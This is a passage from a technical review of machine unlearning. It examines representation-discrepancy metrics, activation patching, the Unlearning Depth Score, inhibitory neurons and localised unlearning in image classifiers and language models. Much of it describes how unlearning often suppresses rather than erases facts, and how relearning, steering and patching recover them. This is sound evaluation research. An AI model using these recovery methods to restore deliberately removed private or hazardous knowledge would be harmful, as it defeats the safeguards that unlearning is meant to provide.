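| ReprUnl | 0.079 | 85.61% | 2.8% |
| LTD | 0.099 | 85.49% | 0.0% |
| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.40% | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.139 | 79.62% | 0.3% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.144 | 84.44% | 0.0% |
| AMUN | 0.151 | 78.00% | 2.1% |
| Random labels | 0.160 | 75.46% | 0.4% |

Across the methods, accuracy falls as the discrepancy rises, except for NegGrad+. The pattern is similar on Oxford-IIIT Pets, a set of cat and dog photographs.

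The original model scores almost as well as the retrained one because the directional discrepancy only penalises missing features. The original has nearly all the features that help with flowers, and its extra features for the 20 forgotten classes don't raise its discrepancy. After IU, the model had barely changed and still recognised every forget image, yet IU has the lowest discrepancy of the eight methods. A low discrepancy in one direction therefore doesn't prove forgetting. Judging whether a model has forgotten requires the discrepancy in both directions.

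The table is also weak evidence that unlearning needs to learn new features. Leaving the original model unchanged would have come within 0.6 points of retraining on flowers, so most of what the unlearned models lacked must have been present before unlearning. More likely, the unlearning methods inadvertently damaged general features, many of which probably came from pretraining. Most methods used learning rates between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-1}$, higher than the $5\times10^{-5}$ used in the original training, which may have contributed to the damage.

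### Relearning and feature repair

Dolgova and colleagues next tested partial relearning by freezing each network, training a new head on the retain set plus half of the forget images, and measuring accuracy on the whole forget set. Methods with a larger two-sided discrepancy on forget images had accuracy further from that of a retrained model treated the same way. The original model and IU formed a separate cluster, probably because they still had the features that make the forgotten classes easy to recognise.

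The evidence for this relationship is a scatter plot of only a few methods, and it covers the size of the gap, not its direction. Some unlearned models recovered the forgotten classes better than the retrained model did and others worse, and these two outcomes have opposite implications for someone worried about leaks. Recovery also depends on including the forget images when training the new head. When the head was trained on the retain set alone, forget accuracy was 0.0% for every method, even IU.

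Yong and colleagues measured how quickly models learned the forgotten class by fine-tuning them on five of its images until they recognised 90% of its test images. Seven of the ten retrained models reached 90%, after 44 to 48 epochs. SSD, which shrinks weights important to the forget set, took 25 to 35 epochs, and the trained version of POUR took 15 or 16 in the two of its three runs that succeeded. Amnesiac unlearning never reached 90%, although its features were among the least like those of retrained models. A large mismatch in features can thus hinder relearning as well as help it.

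To test whether the mismatch causes the gaps, Dolgova and colleagues edited the features of models unlearned with SalUn, LTD, AMUN and NegGrad+. They paired each model with a retrained one of the same seed. For each missing feature, they extended the unlearned model's activations with one number, the retrained model's response for that feature. For each extra feature, they subtracted its component from the activations. They corrected about a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the measured discrepancy, training a new head each time.

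Restoring missing features in SalUn's models recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers and pets. Replacing extra features with missing ones also brought relearning much closer to that of retrained models. Adding random features instead, as a control, did not produce the same improvement on the transfer tasks. In the relearning test, the control still removed the extra features, but it narrowed SalUn's gap with retrained models less and widened AMUN's. The targeted corrections also worked on forget images that were not used to choose them.

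These experiments go beyond correlation, but the control is weaker than it looks because each random feature was a projection of the unlearned model's own activations, which a linear head can already compute. The control therefore added no information, while the real intervention added information from a retrained model. A fairer control would add features from the retrained model that the unlearned model already had. If those helped much less, there would be stronger evidence that the improvement came specifically from the missing features.

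### Cost and choice of reference

Three sets of 20 models require 60 retrainings for a single deletion request, if the sets don't overlap, plus 60 original models and 60 runs of each unlearning method. A developer who can retrain even one model without the deleted data has an exactly unlearned model and needs no approximation. The repairs have the same problem, since they copy features from retrained models. The measure is therefore useful for studying methods on small networks, and developers might learn from the results which methods to trust on large ones.

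Smaller groups would save computation but make the comparison less reliable. With groups of 10, 20 and 30 ResNet-56 models, the broad differences between methods persisted, but individual discrepancies changed. Two independent sets of retrained models also became more similar as the groups grew, because each set was more likely to contain a match for any given feature. Using CKA with a single retrained model can be even less reliable. By that measure, ResNet-56 models unlearned with AMUN were about as similar to the chosen retrained model as another retrained model was, or slightly more similar.

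For models trained in stages, some methods may be unable to match retraining. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) study methods that use only gradients on the forget set. They prove for a type of linear regression that if two models learn the same data sets in opposite orders and then undergo the same gradient ascent, their predictions diverge exponentially, so at most one of them can stay close to the retrained model. In experiments with language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, the order of the training stages also affected how quickly the models forgot and how much of their other abilities they lost. The result does not cover methods that also train on the retain set, which include several of the eight above.

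## Tracing surviving knowledge in language models

To find which changes in an unlearned model keep a forgotten answer from appearing, researchers copy internal states from one language model into another and check whether the answer returns or disappears. Comparing whole layers can show that an unlearned model differs from a retrained one, but it can't identify these changes.

### Attention and value vectors

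Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each one. Every layer adds two terms to this state:

$$X^{\ell+1}=X^{\ell}+A^{\ell}+M^{\ell}.$$

The attention output $A^{\ell}$ brings in information from earlier tokens. It comes from several attention heads, each of which computes two sets of numbers for every token, called queries and keys. How well a token's query matches an earlier token's key determines how much the head draws on that earlier token. The term $M^{\ell}$ comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the output layer converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

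Many researchers regard the MLPs as the main store of facts. An MLP's output is a weighted sum,

$$M^{\ell}=\sum_j m_j\,v_j,$$

in which the value vectors $v_j$ are fixed weights and the coefficients $m_j$ depend on the text. In the invented example of the river Teln, one value vector might raise the probability of "Teln", with a coefficient that is large only when the text mentions Tarnholt. An update could hide the fact by bringing this coefficient down to zero, or remove it by changing the value vector. Real facts usually involve many value vectors in several layers.

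### How activation patching works

In activation patching, a researcher runs a source model on a question and saves its hidden state at one layer and token. She then runs a recipient model on the same question, replaces its state at that layer and token with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers run. Finally, she measures how the probability of the answer has changed. The source and recipient can also be the same model given two different prompts.

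Copying from the original model into the unlearned one tests which changes cause the forgetting. If restoring a layer's coefficients brings back "Teln", the change in those coefficients was blocking the answer. Copying in the other direction tests what information the unlearned model's states still carry. If the original model still answers "Teln" with those states in place, those states apparently still contain the fact.

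### Restoring parts of the original model

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, copied parts of the original model into the unlearned one. They had unlearned ten familiar concepts, such as Harry Potter or the Olympic Games, from each of two models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. They used gradient difference and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer, here typically a refusal, over another. The training passages came from OLMo's own pretraining data and from a replica of LLaMA's.

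In three separate experiments, they restored the MLP coefficients, the value vectors or the attention outputs, always in five neighbouring layers at a time. They measured the effect with the Knowledge Recovery Score,

$$\mathrm{KRS}=1-\frac{\mathrm{MSE}(L^{\text{restored}},L)}{\mathrm{MSE}(L^{\text{unlearned}},L)},$$

where $L$ stands for the original model's scores for every possible next token and MSE is the mean squared difference. They averaged the differences over 30 generated tokens and ten questions per concept. If unlearning moves the scores by 5.0 on this measure and restoration reduces the difference to 1.0, the KRS is 0.8.

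Restoring one component can also change the other two in later layers, so a stricter version of the experiments held those two at their unlearned values.

| Restored component | Best KRS | Best KRS with the others held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | below 0.001 | very small |
| Attention outputs | above 0.3 | about 0.08 (LLaMA), 0.2 (OLMo) |
| Coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
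| Coefficients and attention outputs | above 0.9 | not applicable |

Hong and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves the knowledge in the value vectors intact but changes how the model retrieves it, mainly through the coefficients of the last layers.

The value-vector result is weak evidence by itself. If unlearning had altered both the value vectors and their coefficients, restoring only the vectors would achieve little, because the coefficients would still keep them switched off. However, restoring the coefficients brought back most of the original output while the value vectors kept their unlearned values, so the vectors in the last layers must still have worked.

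It is less clear that the rest of the unlearned model still encoded the facts. The restored coefficients came from the original model's run on the same question, so they reflected everything its earlier layers had retrieved. The experiment shows where a repair is sufficient, and a repair close to the output is likely to work whatever happened in earlier layers. The KRS also covers the scores of all tokens, including those that begin a refusal, so part of the recovery after DPO may be the model returning to its ordinary way of answering.

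The late coefficients contribute to answers on every topic, so Hong and colleagues expected unlearning to affect unrelated answers too. With four fine-tuning methods, answers to unrelated questions did move further from the originals as forgetting progressed. This fits their account, but many other kinds of damage from long fine-tuning would produce the same pattern.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

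*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) reverses the direction of copying and adds a retrained model for comparison. Its Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) ranges from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means the original model can still recover the fact from the unlearned model's states, and 1 means it can recover the fact no better from those states than from the retrained model's.

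The recipient is always the original model. The researcher gives it a question and its correct answer and records the log-probability of each token in the answer's key phrase, such as a name or a date. Then, one layer at a time, she replaces the hidden states from which the model predicts these tokens and records how far their average log-probability drops.

In stage 1 the source is the retrained model, and the drop at layer $l$ is $\Delta^{S1}_l$. A large drop means that the original model encodes something about the fact at that layer that the retrained model lacks. In stage 2 the source is the unlearned model, and the drop is $\Delta^{S2}_l$. The score uses only the set $K$ of layers with a stage 1 drop above 0.05, since smaller drops could be noise:

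$$\mathrm{UDS}=\frac{\sum_{l\in K}\Delta^{S1}_l\cdot\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\Delta^{S2}_l/\Delta^{S1}_l,\,0,\,1\right)}{\sum_{l\in K}\Delta^{S1}_l}.$$

The clip function sets ratios below 0 to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1.

Suppose two layers pass the threshold for the Teln question. At layer 8, the retrained model's state lowers the log-probability of "Teln" by 0.5 and the unlearned model's state lowers it by 0.1, a ratio of 0.2. At layer 14, the drops are 1.5 and 1.2, a ratio of 0.8. The score is

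$$\frac{0.5\times0.2+1.5\times0.8}{0.5+1.5}=0.65.$$

The unlearned model has lost most of what the original could use at the later layer, but little at the earlier one. A model's overall score is the average of its scores on all questions.

Late layers get more weight because the stage 1 drop tends to grow with depth. In one example from the paper, it grew from 0.05 at layer 7 to 1.71 at the last of the model's 16 layers. Patching the last layer replaces almost everything except the output layer, so the most heavily weighted ratio is close to an ordinary output test. The ratios for individual layers are therefore better evidence of depth than the total.

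### Testing the score against other metrics

Lee and colleagues compared UDS with 19 other metrics, using TOFU and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. To test whether each metric detects knowledge, they used 60 models, half of which were trained on the forget set. They report the probability that a metric correctly ranks a random pair of these models, one from each half, where guessing would give 0.5.

They used 150 unlearned models, produced by eight methods with various settings, only to test stability. They checked whether each metric stayed the same after they compressed the weights to 4 bits. They also trained each model on the forget set for one epoch and checked whether the metric changed as much as it did for a retrained model. The table shows five of the 20 metrics. The overall score combines the other columns, and 1 is the best score in every column.

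| Metric | Detects knowledge | Stable under compression | Stable under relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.051 |

The logit lens applies the original model's output layer directly to a hidden state from an earlier layer. Extraction strength measures how much of an answer the model can complete word for word.

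UDS had the best overall score, but it was only slightly better than the truth ratio at detecting knowledge. The stability results are harder to compare because each metric was tested only on models that kept at least 80% of their utility and that the metric itself classed as unlearned, so the subset of the 150 models differed between metrics.

Lee and colleagues suggest that developers could rely on UDS and skip separate tests of compression and relearning, but the evidence doesn't fully support this. The stability test compared each metric with itself to see whether the score changed as expected. It did not check whether models with a high UDS stayed unable to answer, and a model's answers could still return while its hidden states stay much the same.

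A UDS of 0.77 best separated the 30 models that had learned the facts from the 30 that had not. Among the configurations that did best on output measures, only two of the eight methods scored higher. AltPO, which trains the model to prefer a plausible alternative answer, scored 0.82, and UNDIAL, which trains it to imitate its own predictions with the correct token made less likely, scored 0.87. NPO scored 0.62, gradient difference 0.52, and plain training on "I don't know" 0.25.

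### The recipient's own knowledge

The recipient in these tests already stores the fact, so it might complete the answer without using the patched states. Patching replaces hidden states only at the positions where the model predicts the answer, leaving those for the question intact. In the Teln example, the original model's later layers could still retrieve the river from its own hidden state for "Tarnholt". A small drop would then reflect knowledge stored in the recipient rather than in the source.

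The stage 1 comparison addresses much of this objection, because it puts the retrained model's states into the same recipient, at the same places, with the same question. Where the recipient can complete the answer unaided, these states lower the answer's log-probability little or not at all, so the layer fails the threshold or has little weight. In the paper's example, a model was trained with DPO to refuse, so that it would forget that an author wrote "historical fiction". At layer 11, the retrained model's state reduced the log-probability of this phrase by 0.84, while the unlearned model's state reduced it by only 0.09, so the recipient evidently did not recover the answer from just any state.

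However, the two sources may differ in more than knowledge. A retrained model will probably predict another genre, and its hidden state may favour that genre over the recipient's own answer. The hidden state of a model trained to refuse may favour no genre and so interfere less. The ratio would then be low even if the unlearned model had retained no knowledge. Applying the same refusal training to the retrained model and using the result as a source would test this. If its hidden states also caused only small drops, a low UDS would not be evidence of surviving knowledge.

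The same ambiguity affects the comparison with the logit lens. For "historical fiction", the logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.80 and UDS gave 0.21. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning had distorted the hidden states, so the output layer could not decode them directly, but the original model's later layers still could. Those later layers could also have supplied part of the answer themselves.

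A high score is ambiguous too. A state that unlearning has scrambled will disrupt the recipient whether or not the state still contains the fact, and the clip function hides how far a drop exceeds the retrained model's. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend checking the model's general abilities alongside the score.

The position of the scored words can also affect the score. In a model trained to reply "I don't know", yes/no questions had an average UDS of 0.62, while every other type of question averaged less than 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" negates a yes/no answer and so changes deeper layers. But the difference may come from the test format. "Yes" is the first word of its answer, where a refusal would begin. For most other questions, the test supplies opening words such as "The author's full name is", so scoring starts after that point.

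Developers without a retrained model can still run stage 2 alone. Ranking the 150 models by their average stage 2 drop gave almost the same order as the full score (a rank correlation of 0.994). Stage 2 alone is useful for choosing between methods, but it leaves out the comparison needed to answer the objection. Another solution is to use a recipient that never learned the fact, as in the TULIP experiment in the next section.

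### Neurons that inhibit the answer

Patching can indicate that knowledge survives without revealing how the model stops expressing it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for neurons that had learned to push against the correct answer. By a neuron they mean a single number in the output of an attention or MLP component. They score its contribution to the probability $P$ of the answer as

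$$A_i=h_i\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial h_i},$$

where $h_i$ is the neuron's value. A positive contribution supports the answer and a negative one inhibits it.

Erasing knowledge should shrink the positive contributions to the answer, whereas hiding it could leave them unchanged and strengthen the negative ones. Suppose two neurons contribute 0.4 and −0.1 to "Teln" before unlearning. Values of 0.1 and −0.1 afterwards would suggest erasure, and 0.4 and −0.5 would suggest suppression. Yang and colleagues call neurons that come to inhibit the answer during unlearning "spurious unlearning neurons".

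The study used FaithUn, a set of 664 questions about 200 celebrities, and unlearned 5% of them in the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2. With most methods, the negative contributions grew more than the positive ones shrank. After unlearning with gradient difference, the negative contributions appeared mainly in the attention queries and keys, where they could weaken the link between the end of the question and the celebrity's name. The positive contributions shrank only in the last layers.

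Two features of the measurement make inhibition look larger. First, a positive contribution can fall only to zero in Yang and colleagues' count, whereas a negative one can grow without limit. Second, the gradient of a probability depends on the probability itself. For a one-word answer with a single rival, the gradient is proportional to $P(1-P)$, which is about 0.01 when $P$ is 99% and 0.25 when $P$ is 50%. If unlearning reduced the answer's probability from 99% to 50%, every contribution, positive or negative, could become about 25 times larger without any neuron changing its effect on the underlying scores. This might explain why Yang and colleagues also found that positive contributions increased after unlearning with gradient difference. Measuring contributions to the log-odds of the answer would avoid this second problem.

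Their remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to the gradient-difference loss:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{GD}}+\lambda\sum_{i\in N}\left(A_i^{t}-A_i^{t-1}\right)^2.$$

Here $N$ contains everything with a negative contribution, $t$ is the current training step and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To save computation, SSIUU calculates contributions for weights instead of neurons. The penalty discourages sudden growth in inhibition, so training has to lower the loss mainly by reducing the positive contributions. But the penalty compares each step only with the previous one, so many small increases in inhibition could still add up.

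With SSIUU, the positive contributions shrank across a wide range of layers and components, and the negative ones grew much less. SSIUU's training penalises nearly the same quantity, so this result mostly confirms that the penalty works as intended. Relearning is a more independent test. After further training on a tenth of the forget set, the Llama model unlearned with SSIUU answered 15% of the remaining forgotten questions correctly, compared with 48% for plain gradient difference and 18% for NPO. Only about 30 questions remained, so the gap between NPO and SSIUU is roughly one question.

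Yang and colleagues also used the logit lens to check whether hidden states favoured the correct answer over a random wrong one. After unlearning with gradient difference, the hidden states in layers 18 to 27 favoured the correct answer only about 20% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance. A model that ranks the correct answer lower this consistently still distinguishes it from other answers, so it has not lost the information. After unlearning with SSIUU, the figure was close to 50%.

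### Attention heads that stay active

Some attention heads may still carry an answer after the model has forgotten it. The most detailed evidence comes from knowledge editing, which replaces one fact in a model with another. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* that edited models often return to the old fact when certain text is added to the prompt. A model edited to name a new American president went back to the old answer when the prompt began with the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

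Xie and colleagues ran the edited model with and without such an addition, then copied the final token's state from the run with it into the run without it. Doing this in late layers made the old answer more likely than the new one. The logit lens suggested that some late attention components were adding the old answer to the final token's state, while the MLPs reduced its probability. The researchers traced the effect to particular heads and to directions in the matrices that produce their output. They report a similar pattern in unlearned models, where specific heads and directions also correlate with the return of the forgotten answer.

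The editing results are only limited evidence of stored knowledge because every addition tested used the old answer, in a question, a repetition or a Wikipedia summary. The late heads might have copied the name from the prompt, which a model can do even if it never learned the fact. A fair control would be to insert an unrelated name in the same way and measure how often the model repeats it.

### Changes in the late layers

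Layer-by-layer comparisons also suggest that many unlearning methods leave the earlier processing mostly intact. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on news articles and on private details from the Enron email collection, then applied 19 methods to remove those details. They used CKA to compare the hidden states of representative unlearned models with those of the original at each of the 28 layers.

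With NPO, hidden-state similarity stayed above 0.98 until layer 24 and then fell sharply. Methods that train on substitute answers changed the hidden states even less. RMU changed them most, with similarity falling to 0.83 at layer 20. The drop occurred there partly because Chen and colleagues applied RMU's loss at layer 20 and updated only layers 20 to 27.

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across languages. They translated TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on facts about its fictitious authors in one or more of these languages. They then used DPO to make the models refuse questions about 1% of the authors. For the same question, the hidden states before and after unlearning pointed in almost the same direction in the early and middle layers but diverged in the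 late ones.

Forgetting also transferred between languages. A Qwen model that had learned about the authors in Turkish answered only 11% of the English questions about the forget set. Unlearning in English nevertheless reduced its Turkish score from 99% to about 44%. Xiang and colleagues suggest that questions in both languages activate shared internal representations, and that unlearning mainly blocks the later step of turning these into words.

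High similarity between hidden states doesn't prove that a fact is still there, because even unrelated questions produce states that point in similar directions, and a single fact may account for only a small part of a state. Changes in the late layers aren't unique to suppression either, since image classifiers also have most of their forget-loss gradient there.

In another analysis, Xiang and colleagues projected the hidden states onto the two directions along which they varied most. For Chinese questions, the states before and after unlearning formed clearly separate groups by layer 10, but for English questions they often stayed in the same broad group. The unlearned states also did not return to where they were before the model had learned any of the authors. Xiang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of suppression, but the right reference is a model retrained on the other 99% of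 the authors, and learning those authors could also move its states.

The steering experiment by Xiang and colleagues is much stronger evidence. They unlearned a different group of authors, averaged the resulting change in hidden states over English questions, and subtracted this direction from the first unlearned model's hidden states as it answered. The correction recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, and it also helped in the other languages. Random directions of the same size had a much smaller effect. Since the direction came from other authors, it could not have supplied the missing facts. These figures are a worst case because they chose the correction strength that recovered the most.

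### Methods that change the middle layers

If most methods leave the middle layers intact, changing those layers might remove more knowledge. RMU acts directly on hidden states, but its results are inconclusive. In Chen and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on 50 examples restored 18% of the targeted private details after RMU and 57% after NPO, compared with 13% in a retrained model. But RMU also reduced the score on questions about the news from 27.4 to 8.4. A model this damaged may be hard to retrain for reasons unrelated to the private details.

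In Yang and colleagues' tests, RMU acted at layer 7 of a model with the same number of layers and did little general damage. Further training on a tenth of the forget set restored 53% of the other answers, more than it did for gradient difference or NPO. RMU's UDS of 0.67 placed it fifth of eight methods, behind AltPO and SimNPO (a simpler form of NPO), even though both train only on the outputs. Acting at an early or middle layer therefore doesn't guarantee deeper removal.

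The destination of the hidden states may matter as much as the layer. Instead of RMU's random vector, Chen and colleagues use the states of the base model, which had not yet trained on the private emails, as the target:

$$\sum_{l\ge l_0}\alpha_l\left\lVert h_l-h_l^{\text{base}}\right\rVert^2.$$

The weights $\alpha_l$ control how much each layer counts. When this anchoring began at layer $l_0=20$, fine-tuning restored 34% of the targeted details, and the question-answering score stayed at 27.7. Fine-tuning restored 48% when anchoring began at layer 16, because later layers drifted back towards the original model's states, and 49% when it began at layer 24. The best version avoided RMU's general damage, but attackers could still recover more than twice as many private details from it as from the retrained model.

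## Locating knowledge in a language model before removing it

If unlearning often blocks a fact from reaching the output without removing it, one possible remedy is to find where the model stores the fact and change only that part. Researchers disagree about whether this helps, partly because they define "finding" a fact differently.

### Circuits and two kinds of localisation

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour, such as naming the river that runs through a town. The components are usually attention heads and MLPs, or the weight matrices inside them. Interpretability researchers describe the circuit for recalling facts as having two stages. During fact lookup, MLPs in fairly early layers add stored information about a subject to the hidden state for its name. During attribute extraction, later attention heads and MLPs pick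 out the requested detail, move it to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer.

In the invented example, lookup adds the river Teln to the hidden state for "Tarnholt", perhaps along with the region and the population. Extraction then selects "Teln" because the question asks about a river. If an update damages only this extraction step, the model may still retrieve "Teln" through other components when the question is in a different format. Later components can't extract "Teln" if the update stops lookup from adding it.

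Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, distinguish two kinds of localisation. Output tracing scores each component by how much it affects the answer. One version, causal tracing, adds noise to the input so that the model no longer answers correctly, then restores one component at a time to its original state and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. Attribution patching is a faster approximation of causal tracing. Guo and colleagues expected both methods to favour extraction components, which act directly on the output. The second kind of localisation looks for components that do a specific intermediate job, in this case looking up the fact.

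Output tracing is still in use. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, choose the layers to unlearn by causal tracing.

### Finding the lookup layers

Guo and colleagues studied two sets of facts that Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B had learned in pretraining. The first set matches 1,567 athletes with basketball, baseball or football. The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to predict an athlete's sport. Probe accuracy rose quickly across layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models, so they chose the MLPs in those layers as the lookup components. Some attention heads in these layers also affected probe accuracy, but Guo and colleagues left them out because earlier work attributes lookup mainly to MLPs.

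The second set, CounterFact, covers many kinds of facts, so its answers don't fall into a few classes that a probe could learn. Here the researchers used path patching, which changes only what one component sends to another. They first found the components that directly affect the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one, and treated these as the extraction stage. Then they found the MLPs that affect this preference through the extraction components. This second search also measures effects on the output, though indirect ones, so the two kinds of localisation are less distinct for CounterFact than for the athletes.

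### Results of training only the lookup layers

Guo and colleagues trained different parts of the models on the same losses and compared the results. The lookup, output-tracing and random selections all contained the same number of weights. They also trained all MLPs or the whole model as further baselines. Every loss included terms for the remaining facts and for general text.

One task was to make the models forget the sport of every basketball player. The table gives accuracy on these players with the original prompt ("Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of") and with multiple-choice questions that offer four sports. MMLU is an exam covering many subjects.

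| Components trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

When attribution patching was used to select what to train, the models never completed the original prompt correctly but still chose basketball in three quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup layers largely prevented this, as did training the whole model, which came within nine points of the lookup layers' result. Random selection is not a useful control here, because those models had not forgotten the answer even to the original prompt.

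An accuracy of 11% is also lower than the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the models had learned to avoid "basketball". They could do this without losing any knowledge about individual players, since every player in the forget set has the same answer.

The editing experiments avoid this problem. Guo and colleagues took 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports and trained the models to give each one a wrong sport. When they trained the lookup layers, the new answers carried over to multiple-choice questions, where accuracy was more than 40 percentage points higher than when they trained the components chosen by causal tracing or the whole model. On these questions, training the lookup layers also worked better than training any other selection, including random MLPs, for both the athletes and CounterFact. This is the strongest evidence that the location of the lookup layers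 matters.

The relearning results are less clear. Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Accuracy rose to as much as 63% in models edited using causal tracing, but only to about 20% in those edited at the lookup layers. However, editing the whole model, all MLPs, random components or random MLPs gave results comparable to editing the lookup layers. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against output tracing than for lookup. Guessing among three sports would give 33%, so at 20% the models were probably still repeating many of the false answers they had learned. On CounterFact, no version recovered more than 7%, which is too little to rank them.

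Probes for the original sport reached almost 100% accuracy in the early layers after training the components chosen by output tracing, but much lower accuracy after training the lookup layers. Part of this difference comes from where the training took place, because updating later layers can't change the hidden states before them. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model, all MLPs or random MLPs did about as well on this test as training the lookup layers.

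Side effects were small for every selection. MMLU scores in the table differ by less than two points, and on CounterFact, editing the lookup layers affected similar but unrelated facts slightly less. The comparison with the weaker baselines may be somewhat unfair because, for the editing tasks, Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate only for the lookup layers, causal tracing and the whole model, then reused these settings for the other selections.

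### A test with a known storage location

A failed attempt at localised unlearning could mean that location doesn't matter or that the researchers chose the wrong location. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) removed this ambiguity by deciding in advance where the model would store the knowledge. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct on TOFU, with 10% of its authors as the forget set.

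They first fine-tuned each model on only the retain set to get the retrained model. Next they picked 10% of all value vectors at random and trained only these on the forget set, so everything the model learned from the forget set had to be in these vectors, the target region. Finally, they unlearned the forget set by updating either only the target region or only a random region of the same size elsewhere in the model.

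To compare the two, Lee and colleagues measured throughout each run how much of the forget answers and of the retain answers the model could still complete word for word. Plotting forgetting against retention gives a curve, and the area under it is larger when the model forgets more of the forget answers while keeping more of the retain answers. A single measurement could mislead, because one method may only have gone further along the same curve than another. The table shows the average areas over five random seeds. WGA is a weighted form of gradient ascent.

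| Method | Llama, random region | Llama, target region | OLMo, random region | OLMo, target region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

The target region had no consistent advantage, and none of the differences was statistically significant (all $p>0.3$). Five seeds are too few to prove the regions equivalent, but the differences are very small. In a preliminary experiment on ordinary fine-tuned models, three published localisation methods did slightly worse than choosing value vectors at random. The controlled result suggests that better localisation would not have helped them on this measure.

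Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning doesn't depend on a fixed set of weights. However, none of their models forgot very well. When utility had fallen to 95% of its initial value, TOFU's statistical test still easily distinguished even the best models from the retrained one. The experiment also excluded retain data from unlearning, because a developer may not have access to it and because it obscures the effect of the forget data. The results therefore don't cover most practical methods, which train on retain data.

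### Why a random region works as well

Lee and colleagues drew both regions at random from the whole model, so most layers probably contain value vectors from both. An MLP's weighted sum of value vectors then splits into three parts:

$$M=\sum_{j\in\text{target}}m_jv_j+\sum_{j\in\text{random}}m_jv_j+\sum_{\text{others}}m_jv_j.$$

Suppose that, for the question about Tarnholt, the target vectors raise the score of "Teln" by 5 and the random ones have no effect on it. Unlearning can reduce the target vectors' contribution to 0, or leave it at 5 and change the random vectors' contribution to −5. Both updates have the same effect on the output, but the second leaves the vectors that store the fact unchanged, because the researchers froze them.

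The comparison shows that the choice of region makes little difference to how well a model balances forgetting and retention, much as saliency masks and random masks gave similar results in image classifiers. Because it can't distinguish deletion from suppression, it doesn't show whether the facts would be equally hard to recover whichever region was changed.

A follow-up experiment partly addresses this. Instead of using an unlearning loss, Lee and colleagues trained the Llama model to reproduce the retrained model's MLP outputs at every layer, again changing only one region. The random region did about as well as the target region. A probe on the hidden states might then recover no more of the facts than it would from the retrained model, at least for the questions used in training. But the original value vectors would remain, and further training that weakened the compensating ones could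 expose them again.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies mostly test different things. Guo and colleagues selected whole MLPs that have a particular function in the circuit, whereas Lee and colleagues scattered the knowledge over arbitrary value vectors with no common function. A fact learned in pretraining may pass through a lookup stage that other components depend on. The target and random regions in Lee and colleagues' controlled experiment had no such division, so the experiment couldn't show a benefit from acting on an earlier stage.

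The studies also measured different outcomes. Lee and colleagues measured the trade-off between forgetting and utility, where Guo and colleagues also found little difference between selections. The lookup layers had their clearest advantage when the question format changed, which Lee and colleagues did not test. On relearning, random components and random MLPs gave competitive results, which agrees with the view that no particular set of weights is necessary.

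Some disagreement remains about why localisation should help. If location mattered because facts are stored in certain weights, training those weights should have worked better in the controlled test. If it matters because later components depend on the lookup stage, unlearning needs to interrupt the right stage of the computation, and changing many different weights might achieve this. Repeating the controlled test with relearning and multiple-choice questions would show whether forgetting lasts longer when the target region is trained. Confining the new facts to lookup MLPs in one group of models and to later MLPs in another would test whether the stage matters.

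### Forming an answer and reading it out

In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) test by which layer a model has determined its answer. Their experiment resembles activation patching, but the recipient is a model that never learned the fact. The source is a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on all of TOFU, and the recipient is the same base model fine-tuned on TOFU without 5% of its authors. Both models receive the same question and the preceding words of the answer, and the researchers copy the source's hidden state at the last position into the recipient, one layer at a time.

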